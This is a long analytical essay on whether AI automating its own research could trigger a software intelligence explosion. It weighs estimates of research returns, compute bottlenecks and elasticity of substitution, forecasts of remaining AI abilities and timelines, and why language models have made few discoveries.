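Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises Erdil and Besiroglu's work on this question with their colleague Anson Ho. The model behind it, which comes from the economist Charles Jones, is

growth rate of *A* = *θA*^(−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

Here *A* is software efficiency, *E* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. A larger *β* means the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, and a larger *λ* means adding researchers at a given moment helps more. When AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). The growth rate rises as software improves only if *λ* is greater than *β*, which means *r* = *λ*/*β* must be above 1.

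### From chess engines to language models

The pair's best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much each change improves its play, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by counting the tests developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, if twice as many researchers do twice as much work, each doubling of efficiency would take about 15% longer than the last. But the threshold of 1 is only a little over one standard error away, so the chess data does not rule out acceleration.

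They had much less data on four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming (a type of optimisation) and SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For each, they knew only the average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Their median estimates of *r* were above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results was statistically significant. They put more weight on the chess estimate.

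The estimates for some of these fields also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. Patel's loop depends on AI needing less compute to run, which would let a company run more AI researchers. But the vision estimate measures the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much experience a program needs to learn.

Software still looks far more promising than research in general. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also looked at the American economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort grew 5.15%, and dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of about 0.27. Their more careful method gave 0.25. But they warned that this data was only weak evidence that research effort had affected productivity at all.

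Besiroglu told Patel that the software estimates were "a bit ambiguous" about whether automated research would accelerate or lead to "merely exponential growth". This leaves out the least favourable possibility, that growth slows down, which is what his own best estimate of *r*, 0.83, implies.

He also mentioned language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) later gave an estimate for them, using the number of research papers as the measure of effort. The results appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The central estimates of *r* for vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models,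 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold, while the other two intervals start well below it.

Counting papers is a flawed measure because language models rely on ideas from other fields. Residual connections, for example, which pass information past some of a network's layers, owe a lot to computer vision. Papers are also an odd measure of a field whose leading companies spend most of their research money on chips.

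Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Each year, its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, because AI companies divide their research spending roughly that way. These numbers give an *r* of about 0.96, which is half the estimate from papers and just below the threshold. It could be too low, since academic research also contributes to OpenAI's progress and has probably grown more slowly.

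AI 2027 assumed higher returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland's main estimate implies an *r* of about 4, and a more cautious case in the same supplement implies 2.3. These figures are not directly comparable to Epoch's because they measure how valuable an AI's research work becomes, not how efficient the software is. A smarter AI scores higher on this measure even if it costs the same to run.

### A thousand times more researchers

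Research needs chips for experiments as well as researchers, and the condition that *r* must exceed 1 leaves the chips out. In a software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms alone, the number of chips barely changes while the AI workforce grows enormously. Chan and colleagues estimated how large that workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and current models use about 500,000 on a task that would take a human researcher a day. If expert-level AI needed the same computing power to run, OpenAI could have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands.

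How much those extra researchers would achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use a formula in which this elasticity, *σ*, is constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research. If compute *K* and research labour *L* have equal weight, research output is

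*F* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. Starting with both inputs at 1 and increasing only the labour gives these multiples of the original output:

| Research labour, with compute fixed | *σ* = 2 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 0.83 | *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 10 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
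| 1,000,000 times | 250,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |

If the elasticity is 2, researchers can largely make up for the missing chips, perhaps by designing better experiments so that they need to run fewer. If it is 0.5, having a thousand times as many researchers only doubles the output, and having a million times as many adds almost nothing more.

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) works through the case in the third column, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That would prevent a runaway explosion but still allow 30 years of software progress in one year. The speedup is slightly above AI 2027's multiplier of 25, though far below its later multipliers of 250 and 2,000. Someone could therefore accept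 that compute is a bottleneck and still expect very fast progress.

How much AI could speed up research depends heavily on the weights as well as the elasticity. The six researchers on Slack thought that losing compute would hurt them much more than gaining it would help, which is what the formula predicts when the elasticity is below 1. Fitting the formula to their two median answers gives an elasticity of about 0.6. With equal weights, that would mean a ceiling of just over 3, but their answers also imply that compute has only about an eighth of the weight, which raises the ceiling to about 36. These figures are based on six people's guesses, so they aren't reliable estimates.

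Whitfill and Wu worked out how the elasticity and the returns to research effort together determine whether an explosion is possible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion needs an *r* above 1, as before. At exactly 1, only labour's share of the weight counts, so with equal weights *r* would have to exceed 2. Below 1, an explosion is possible only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Human researchers could then set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu found fairly implausible.

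Better research taste, which Kokotajlo relied on for most of the later speed-up, would raise the ceiling. An AI that learns twice as much from each experiment effectively has twice as much compute. Nothing in the formula rules this out, but it doesn't show how good an AI's taste can get.

### Whether software follows hardware

Besiroglu gave Patel several reasons to think compute is hard to replace. He said ordinary software has improved by about 30% a year, roughly the same pace as chips. AI algorithms also kept pace with hardware until deep learning took off. Then companies began using much more compute, and the algorithms started improving faster too.

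Patel doubted that one had caused the other. The companies that bought more chips were also hiring more people, and either could explain faster progress. The forum comment *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while hardware grows fourfold and research labour grows 1.6-fold after adjusting for duplicated work. If labour caused all of the improvement, *r* is well over 2, but if hardware did, adding researchers would achieve almost nothing. We can't tell from the growth rates alone which is right.

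Besiroglu's second reason was that new algorithms tend to come more often from laboratories with many chips than from universities. This has the same problem, because those laboratories also employ many of the best researchers. He then pointed out that many of the major advances were about hardware. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, made better use of chips working in parallel. Flash attention is a faster way to run one part of the transformer, and the Chinchilla scaling law is about how to use training compute well. These are ideas for using compute, but a researcher might not need much compute to come up with one.

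*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), from the University of Chicago's XLab, reported that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. If that holds for future improvements, AIs with few chips would be limited to looking for the less useful ones.

Patel's best counterexample was OpenAI. In its early years, its founders worried in emails about how much more compute Google DeepMind had, but OpenAI later overtook it. He thought Anthropic had since done something similar to OpenAI. Erdil replied that when research needs two inputs, a shortage of either can hold it back. A laboratory with plenty of chips and poor leadership will waste the chips, and a smaller rival with a clear plan can beat it.

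Erdil is right that these cases don't refute him. But his reply also means that comparing companies can hardly ever count against his view, since he can explain a win by either the richer or the poorer laboratory. Early OpenAI was also short of compute by Google's standards, a far milder shortage than having millions of researchers and almost no new chips.

Patel asked whether there was a better historical test, such as a country that needed more bombers and ran out of aluminium. Erdil thought materials were too easy to swap, since an aircraft made of a heavier metal would still fly, though less efficiently. He preferred to compare the quality of an army's leaders with the number of its soldiers, and said excellent leaders with only 100 soldiers would not get far. Patel brought up King Leonidas at Thermopylae, and Erdil replied that the Spartans lost.

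Besiroglu said better evidence might come from AI companies that have several pre-training teams with different numbers of people and different amounts of compute. As far as he knew, none of these companies had published the results. He added that even if they did, the results might not be very informative, because a company has little reason to give a team vastly more people than its compute can support.

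### What four laboratories bought

Four months after the interviews, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies had bought. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. An elasticity of 2, for instance, means that when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rises by 2%.

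Their main estimate was 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes. But this estimate treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year, and models grew enormously between 2014 and 2024. Researchers might learn little about a 2024 model from an experiment that was informative for a 2016 one. In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models, which had become more expensive relative to wages because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. The estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

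So one dataset supports both Kokotajlo and Erdil, depending on how large experiments have to be. The dataset is also not very good, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each company used for research. They took a report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they admit, this assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate has better data behind it, but if it were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely.

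Studies of other industries suggest a bottleneck. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated the elasticity between research equipment and research staff in the United States at 0.7 to 0.8, using patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to measure output. With equal weights, this would limit the gain from unlimited researchers to between 5 and 16 times. But an average over every kind of laboratory equipment may be a poor guide to AI research, where the main equipment is computers that AIs can learn to use better.

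### How large an experiment has to be

The size of experiments also determines whether the second half of Patel's loop works. He argued that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so an AI workforce could run more experiments on the same chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson likewise note that algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, and argue that this could let progress keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of hardware.

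This works if tests on a model of a fixed size, such as GPT-4, stay informative. If researchers need to test ideas on models close to their newest one, better algorithms don't help, because the company will use the savings to train a more capable model with the same chips. A full-size test will then still take as much of the company's compute as before.

Chan and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the evidence on this was mixed. Researchers might learn little from small experiments about what works in very large models. The transformer, for example, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. But researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. Chan and colleagues thought a software-driven explosion would be impossible if the compute needed for experiments had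 to grow in proportion to the size of the largest training runs. They called for more data on whether it does.

They also calculated what would happen if compute were no obstacle. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With full automation, each doubling of software efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the current pace for training efficiency, progress would be more than ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

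Ho and Whitfill had drawn a much less dramatic conclusion from the same estimates. They considered an elasticity of exactly 1, at which fixed compute slows progress but never blocks it completely. Since they gave compute two-thirds of the weight, they divided every estimate of *r* by three, which put all of them below 1. With Chan and colleagues' averages, each doubling would take about 46% more time than the last instead of 24% less. Only the top of the range for language models, 3.21, would still be high enough for an explosion.

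Even without the division by three, the historical estimates may be too high, because they come from years in which companies were rapidly adding chips. Some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from compute. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after pre-training and count researchers without allowing for how good they are. Chan and colleagues observed that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, smarter AIs could speed up research by more than the model allows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to address this by separating improvements that make AI cheaper to run from improvements that let it take over more of the research. But its model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

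Chips are only one possible limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also lists human labour, for any parts of research that AI cannot do. Time is another limit, since large training runs can take three months or more. The Jones model has no such delays and implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress almost at once. Ho and Whitfill illustrated this flaw by imagining infinitely many copies of one brilliant researcher with five minutes to work.

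Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes several of these uncertainties into account in simulating the period after AI completely takes over AI research. It holds experiment compute constant and assumes that software can improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. According to a rough calculation in the Effective Altruism Forum version, the model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast. That makes AI 2027 aggressive but not absurd, even to people who think an explosion is plausible.

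Since the historical data can support almost any answer, Ho and Whitfill proposed collecting new data. A company could randomly give researchers different compute budgets and see how many useful algorithms each group finds. This would be a smaller version of the experiment that Erdil said nobody had run. Other researchers at the company would keep their chips, so the results could understate how much a general shortage would hurt. Testing whether the new algorithms work in the largest models would also take a full-size training run, which few organisations can afford.

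### If AGI came in 2027

Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI arrived in 2027, and Besiroglu conceded that the chance would be "Quite high". He reasoned that the world would not have had time to add very much compute by then, so most of the progress must have come from better algorithms, which would suggest that they could deliver a great deal more. Patel had been treating the date of AGI and the chance of an explosion as separate questions, and he accepted that they were connected.

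The inference is reasonable, but an explosion would not necessarily follow. If better algorithms brought AGI by 2027, people might have found them with the help of a rapidly growing supply of chips. AIs would then have to keep finding better algorithms without that growth, and the elasticity is supposed to measure whether they can. Early AGI would be good evidence that algorithms can achieve more than Besiroglu expected, but weaker evidence that AI could discover better ones without more compute.

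Still, the concession means that much of the disagreement about an explosion was about timing. Besiroglu and Erdil thought AGI was unlikely in 2027 because they expected it to require several more major advances and far more compute than anyone would have by then.

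## Counting the abilities AI still lacked

Erdil told Patel that no existing trend leads to a date for full automation. AI had automated so little of the economy by 2025 that extending that trend, as the economist Robin Hanson likes to do, would put full automation centuries away, which Erdil didn't believe either. He and Besiroglu preferred to count the big abilities AI had gained over the past ten or fifteen years, count the ones it still lacked, and ask how long those would take.

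Besiroglu counted roughly three abilities that AI had gained. Programs mastered complex games such as Go, chess and the video game Dota between 2015 and 2020. AI then gained sophisticated language, followed by abstract reasoning, along with coding and perhaps maths. Training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same period, so AI gained about one ability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute. He suggested that AI still lacked abilities such as staying coherent over very long periods, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and video, as well as text, as fully as humans do.

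### From three abilities to 2045

If three more abilities take three years each, AI gets the last one in 2034, eleven years before Erdil's date. The compute required suggests a longer wait. If each ability takes three orders of magnitude more compute, all three take nine, a billionfold increase. Besiroglu thought compute could grow by three or four more orders of magnitude, enough for one more ability, before the world would be spending a sizeable share of its output on datacentres, power and chip factories.

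Rough arithmetic supports such a limit. Besiroglu put current spending at less than 2% of GDP. If it was 1%, a tenfold increase would take a tenth of the economy and a hundredfold increase would take all of it. Patel guessed that AI used about 5% of the most advanced chipmaking capacity, so switching all of that capacity to AI would give it 20 times as much. Any further increase has to come from better chips, new factories or longer training runs.

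Neither count gives 2045, and neither guest spelled out the missing steps. One possibility is that AI lacks six or seven abilities rather than three, which would take about twenty years at one every three years. Erdil may well have had a longer list in mind, because he thought people who expect AGI soon imagine jobs to be much simpler than they are. A travel agent, for example, books flights and hotels but spends most of the day on other things. Erdil also said that ten or fifteen years ago, researchers could not have conceived of the right innovations to look for. If so, some of the missing abilities may be ones nobody can name yet.

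The other way is to assume that progress slows when compute growth does. The table shows when the third ability would arrive under different assumptions. In the last three rows, training compute keeps growing a little over fivefold a year until around 2030, which adds another three and a half orders of magnitude. It then grows by 30% a year, about as fast as chips improve.

| How the three abilities arrive | Date of the third |
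|---|---|
| One every three years | 2034 |
| One per three orders of magnitude, with compute growing at its old pace | 2037 |
| The same, but compute growth slows in 2030 | 2078 |
| Compute growth slows in 2030, and algorithms keep doubling in efficiency every year | 2049 |
| Compute growth slows in 2030, and algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year | 2046 |

The last two rows also count algorithmic progress toward the first three abilities. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year for thirteen years, it added about four orders of magnitude, so the three abilities took thirteen orders of magnitude of combined progress instead of nine.

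The bottom row is close to Erdil's date, but he never presented this calculation, and the match could be a coincidence. The table is more useful for showing what the date depends on. The more algorithms contributed to past progress, the less it matters if the world runs out of money for chips. If algorithms had contributed nearly everything, three more abilities would take about as long as the last three did, and the date would be about 2038. But Erdil thought that algorithms improve largely because compute grows. If both slowed down together, the date would be later than the last two rows suggest.

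The count of abilities is also very loose. Besiroglu treated Go, chess and Dota as one ability, and reasoning, coding and maths as another. If the last three were counted separately, AI would have gained five abilities in ten years, and at that rate it would gain three more by 2031. Coherence and autonomy also overlap, because an AI that loses track of what it is doing can't work alone for long. Merging them leaves two abilities to go, which at three years each also gives 2031. If six abilities were missing instead of three, the date would be 2043. Nobody has a principled way to choose between these lists, so the count is more useful for understanding why Erdil expected a long wait than for estimating its length.

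### Erdil's written case

Nine days after the episode came out, Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) argued for the same date without counting abilities. His median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

Erdil's main argument was about revenue. He estimated that Americans earn $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home, which suggests a worldwide figure of perhaps $20 trillion. He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level. It would take seven or eight years if revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, but centuries if it kept rising by the same amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023. Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He compared this to internet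 companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then, adjusted for inflation, doubled at most twice more in the next 25 years.

Erdil was wrong, at least about mild slowdowns, to write that the exact figure of 30% didn't matter much because any slowdown would put full automation decades away. Suppose Nvidia needs seven more doublings and the first takes a year. If growth falls by 30% per doubling, all seven take 26 years, or about 20 if the first takes only nine months. If growth falls by 20%, they take 15 years, and if it falls by 10%, just under ten. The revenue data supports some delay, but its length depends on a number that Erdil chose by judgement.

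Erdil's second argument was about the computing power AI needs to work, as opposed to learn. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation. But OpenAI's Deep Research, which looks things up and writes reports, was less than ten times faster than a person. Erdil expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on harder tasks. He therefore guessed that automating all remote work would at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now.

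At 10^15 operations a second per brain, all the brains in the world perform about 10^25. All of Nvidia's datacentre chips at the end of 2024 performed 4 × 10^21. Erdil calculated that if chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, AI would reach 10^26 in twenty years, ten times as much as every human brain combined. If growth were steady, AI would match the brains about four and a half years before that, around 2040. It would not be surprising if the estimate for one brain were off by a factor of ten, which would move the date by four or five years.

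### Intelligent already, but hobbled

Patel suggested that the models might not be missing anything so large. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought of existing models as something like baby AGIs that people were holding back. Developers had trained them on text but not on using Slack or Gmail. Until recently the models had no chance to think before answering, and users gave them only a few minutes' worth of context about a job. Fixing such problems, which Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", ought to be easier than inventing a new kind of intelligence. Patel gave ChatGPT and reasoning as examples. He said that turning a text predictor into a good chatbot took about 1% more compute, and that reasoning had also needed only a small share of the total. He asked why autonomy should be any different.

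Besiroglu replied that people could have said the same of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. Five years earlier, someone might have called it a little AGI that only needed some text and context, but adding those would not have worked. He also thought reasoning looked easy only in hindsight. Anyone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, tens of trillions of tokens of text, and ways to run the model fast enough to train it on long problems. He said autonomy might look just as simple in three or five years, once people had done the work that made it possible.

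Patel answered that researchers in 2015 had nothing to build on, whereas now they had language models. Erdil said AlphaZero had also looked like a foundation. It impressed people at the time by learning without human knowledge, but the approach didn't work very well when researchers tried it on maths.

Besiroglu's point about hindsight is true, but it gives little support to a date of 2045. A forecast depends on how much work remains, and most of the work he listed was already done. He also guessed that autonomy would take only three to five years, which leaves at least ten years for the other two abilities before his date of 2040 or 2041. The comparison with AlphaZero is a stronger argument, because it shows that a system can look general and turn out not to be.

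Later data favours Patel's view of how much a company can get out of a model it already has. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of ability and o1 scored 142.5, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The later reasoning model o3 scored 149 with an only slightly lower loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three but scored only 137.

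So further training added more ability than a better starting model did. Besiroglu had counted reasoning as one of his three big gains, and by this measure OpenAI got much of it without first building a model that predicted text much better. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the testers did not run every model in the same way (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Further training can also be extensive. Anthropic now uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning.

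An index of test scores also can't settle whether a model has everything a job requires. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours review of the year's evidence, Rob Wiblin listed the gap between clean tasks and messy real work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

### Mopping up the rest

Alexander's argument could hold even if Erdil was right about every missing ability. In the first episode, he told Patel that once research was going 10 or 100 times faster, AI could "mop up all of these other things". Progress that might otherwise take until 2070 or 2100 could then fit into a year or two.

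Patel raised something close to Besiroglu's view, that every step since ChatGPT had been harder than the strongest optimists expected. For instance, training a model to reason seemed to have taken at least two years after GPT-4. Alexander rejected the premise. He recalled that in Katja Grace's surveys of AI experts, some respondents had predicted that AI would need five or ten years to reach milestones that it reached within months or had already reached. Forecasts on the site Metaculus had put AGI in about 2050 as of 2020, in about 2040 two or three years before the interview, and in 2030 by the time of the interview. Kokotajlo agreed that some people had been too optimistic, but said he wasn't one of them.

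The surveys are decent evidence that experts underestimated AI, since the milestones arrived earlier than predicted. The Metaculus figures are weaker evidence, because AGI had not arrived and the later forecasts could have been the mistaken ones, as Alexander acknowledged. Neither shows that research will get ten times faster.

In one of his essay's two replies to the idea of mopping up, Erdil argued that a researcher's job is as messy as other remote jobs, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. If he is right, AI needs most of the missing abilities before the great speed-up can begin, which leaves few to add afterward. So far the order of events looks better for Alexander's view. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and few people expect AI to do every remote job by then.

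He also replied that software research needs compute and data. Speeding up research shortens the wait only if the remaining work is research. If the next three abilities need nine orders of magnitude more training compute, a million AI researchers in a datacentre can't supply it and would have to find algorithms that make it unnecessary.

### The training runs of 2026

Kaplan's article suggests that people had already found many such algorithms. He wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent growth in what models could do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models available, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. 10^26 FLOP is only a hundred times Besiroglu's guess for what a human brain uses to learn. 机器之心 reported that Kaplan thought a company might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above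 10^26 FLOP.

This fits poorly with the rule of one ability per three orders of magnitude, which implies that a big new ability needs about a thousand times more training compute. But the word "most" allows for exceptions. The commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. He considered a figure of 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Fable 5, and guessed that Anthropic's next big run would use about 1.5 × 10^27. Even these figures fall far short of a thousandfold jump. According to the thread, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company had not simply moved the compute to a later stage of training.

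If frontier models used so little, companies had also not used up much of the three or four orders of magnitude that Besiroglu thought remained. They might still be able to make single training runs much larger before the cost seriously burdened the economy.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own index of ability had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration came in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning were on the rise. A steady rate of one new ability every three years looks like a poor description of that period, although the index doesn't count abilities.

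Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need large amounts of it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. His figure covers what it took to train each model, but not the experiments that showed Anthropic how to train it so efficiently. Kaplan's figures are consistent with Erdil's view that better algorithms depend on compute for experiments.

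Some of Anthropic's recent speed-up may support him. METR had guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for them. In Tadepalli's model, progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and research compute raised to the power 0.45. Once the model allows for the extra compute, AI's share falls below half.

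It is also unclear how much of "algorithmic progress" comes from new designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or a little less than a doubling every year. That rate is close to the one in the fourth row of the table, which gave 2049.

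But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and Erdil had argued that the most important innovations work only at large scale. Small tests would miss those gains, so algorithms may have improved faster than this at the frontier. But if new algorithms help only in ever larger models, they should stop helping when models stop growing, and algorithmic progress would slow along with growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepted that this weakens the case for an explosion but thought the effect was probably small. He reasoned that AI companies likely measure their progress every few months, and that the scale of training changes too little in that time to distort the results much. He was guessing at how they measure it, and asked them to publish the data.

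Erdil's forecast has moved only five years in the direction of this evidence, to 2040. His view of an intelligence explosion seems to have changed more. In the essay, he gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He later gave a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. That explosion may be easier to achieve, because he didn't specify a minimum rate of progress or a limit on chips, but it would have to happen within about two years.

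## Why language models had made no discoveries

Patel asked both pairs of guests why language models, which have read almost everything people have put online, had not made "a single new discovery" by using a fact from one field to solve a problem in another. He had already asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the same question. Patel thought that someone who knew that much ought to keep noticing such connections. His example was a man who saw that a lack of magnesium affects the brain in a similar way to a migraine. The man suggested magnesium supplements, which by Patel's account cured a lot of migraines.

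The answer matters for the forecasts. If models lacked some basic kind of creativity, that would add another major ability to Erdil and Besiroglu's list of what was missing. If they had made no discoveries because nobody had trained them to look for such links, training might fix the problem quickly.

### Noticing is harder than checking

Alexander told Patel that people are also bad at noticing links between things they know. English speakers use "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps" all their lives without noticing that they share an old root meaning luck or occurrence. The link seems obvious once they read it in an etymological dictionary. But plenty of other words look related and aren't, so a person who checked every resemblance would mostly waste time. Someone who knew a million facts could compare about 500 billion pairs, nearly all worthless.

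Patel disagreed, because some people do find such links. David Anthony, who wrote *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*, noticed that languages across India and Europe share their words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse". Wheels and carts are only about 6,000 years old, so the languages must descend from one group that already had them. Genetic evidence for such a group, the Yamnaya, came about a decade later.

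Alexander thought Anthony had succeeded through years of thought, some luck and good heuristics, or rules of thumb for which ideas deserve attention. Chess engines need similar rules for picking promising moves, since they can't examine every possible sequence. Alexander imagined an AI system that compared words in pairs, wrote the similar ones on a scratch pad and thought harder when many of one type turned up. He doubted that anyone had tried this, and expected that the AI of 2025 would face too many combinations to handle if someone did.

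This explains why knowledge alone isn't enough, but it also partly supports Patel's point. If people have good heuristics for discovery and models don't, models lack something, and the question is how hard it would be to supply.

Kokotajlo thought getting language models to make discoveries might not be very hard. He told Patel that people had often declared the models a dead end because of some limitation, and that new models had overcome it a year or two later. He gave three possible reasons for the lack of discoveries so far. The first was that hardly anyone had seriously tried to build scaffolding for the task, meaning software that organises a model's work into steps and keeps its notes. Patel thought Google DeepMind had tried. The second was that the models might still be too small. Kokotajlo gave most weight to the third, which was training. Models learn to predict text, which does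 little to make them look for unnoticed connections, and he thought an AI was usually bad at something because nobody had trained it to do it.

Patel said that discoveries were valuable enough that companies would want to train models to make them. Kokotajlo answered that setting up the training would be "really gnarly", and Patel replied that this might be a reason to expect AGI to arrive later. Kokotajlo expected superhuman coders to speed up work on this problem too.

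Patel also said that his puzzle could support a faster forecast. If models lack only general intelligence, an AI that gained it could immediately use everything people have ever written, which no human can do. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that his scenario might be too slow because it took little account of this.

### Solving problems and inventing concepts

Two weeks later, Erdil made a stronger claim. He said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a mathematician. Patel objected that reasoning models had existed for only six months. Besiroglu thought six months was a long time, since one mathematician could do a lot in that time while producing far less text than the models had.

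Erdil thought that knowledge made the models look cleverer than they were. A hard question might depend on an obscure theorem from 1850. A person who had never heard of the theorem would need to be creative to answer, but a large model has it memorized. Given how much knowledge the models had, he found it remarkable that there was "no interesting recombination" of ideas from different fields. He would have accepted even something small enough for the maths column of a Sunday magazine.

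Besiroglu distinguished solving a problem from finding a new way to think about a whole set of problems. He told Patel that models already beat most undergraduates at questions that can be cleanly separated from their context, but were much worse at devising new conceptual schemes or working out which directions would lead to a big advance later. He considered that kind of work part of AI research too, and one reason AI research would be difficult to automate.

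Between them, Erdil and Besiroglu had described three abilities that models lacked: combining known ideas in interesting ways, inventing concepts and choosing good directions for research. An AI could learn to combine ideas that way without learning the other two.

### Moravec's paradox

Besiroglu thought people misread success in mathematics because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but struggled to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Erdil's most extreme example was multiplying hundred-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do in their head but was one of the first things computers mastered. He also mentioned long chains of formal logic.

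The usual explanation is that animals have been seeing, moving and finding food for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made their brains very good at it. Besiroglu told Patel that advanced language emerged perhaps 100,000 years ago, and chess is much newer. Evolution has had little time to improve such skills, and there was less pressure to improve them because they mattered less for survival. If so, even the best human mathematicians may be far below what is possible, and a machine can overtake them fairly easily, though a toddler's eyesight and balance are much harder to beat.

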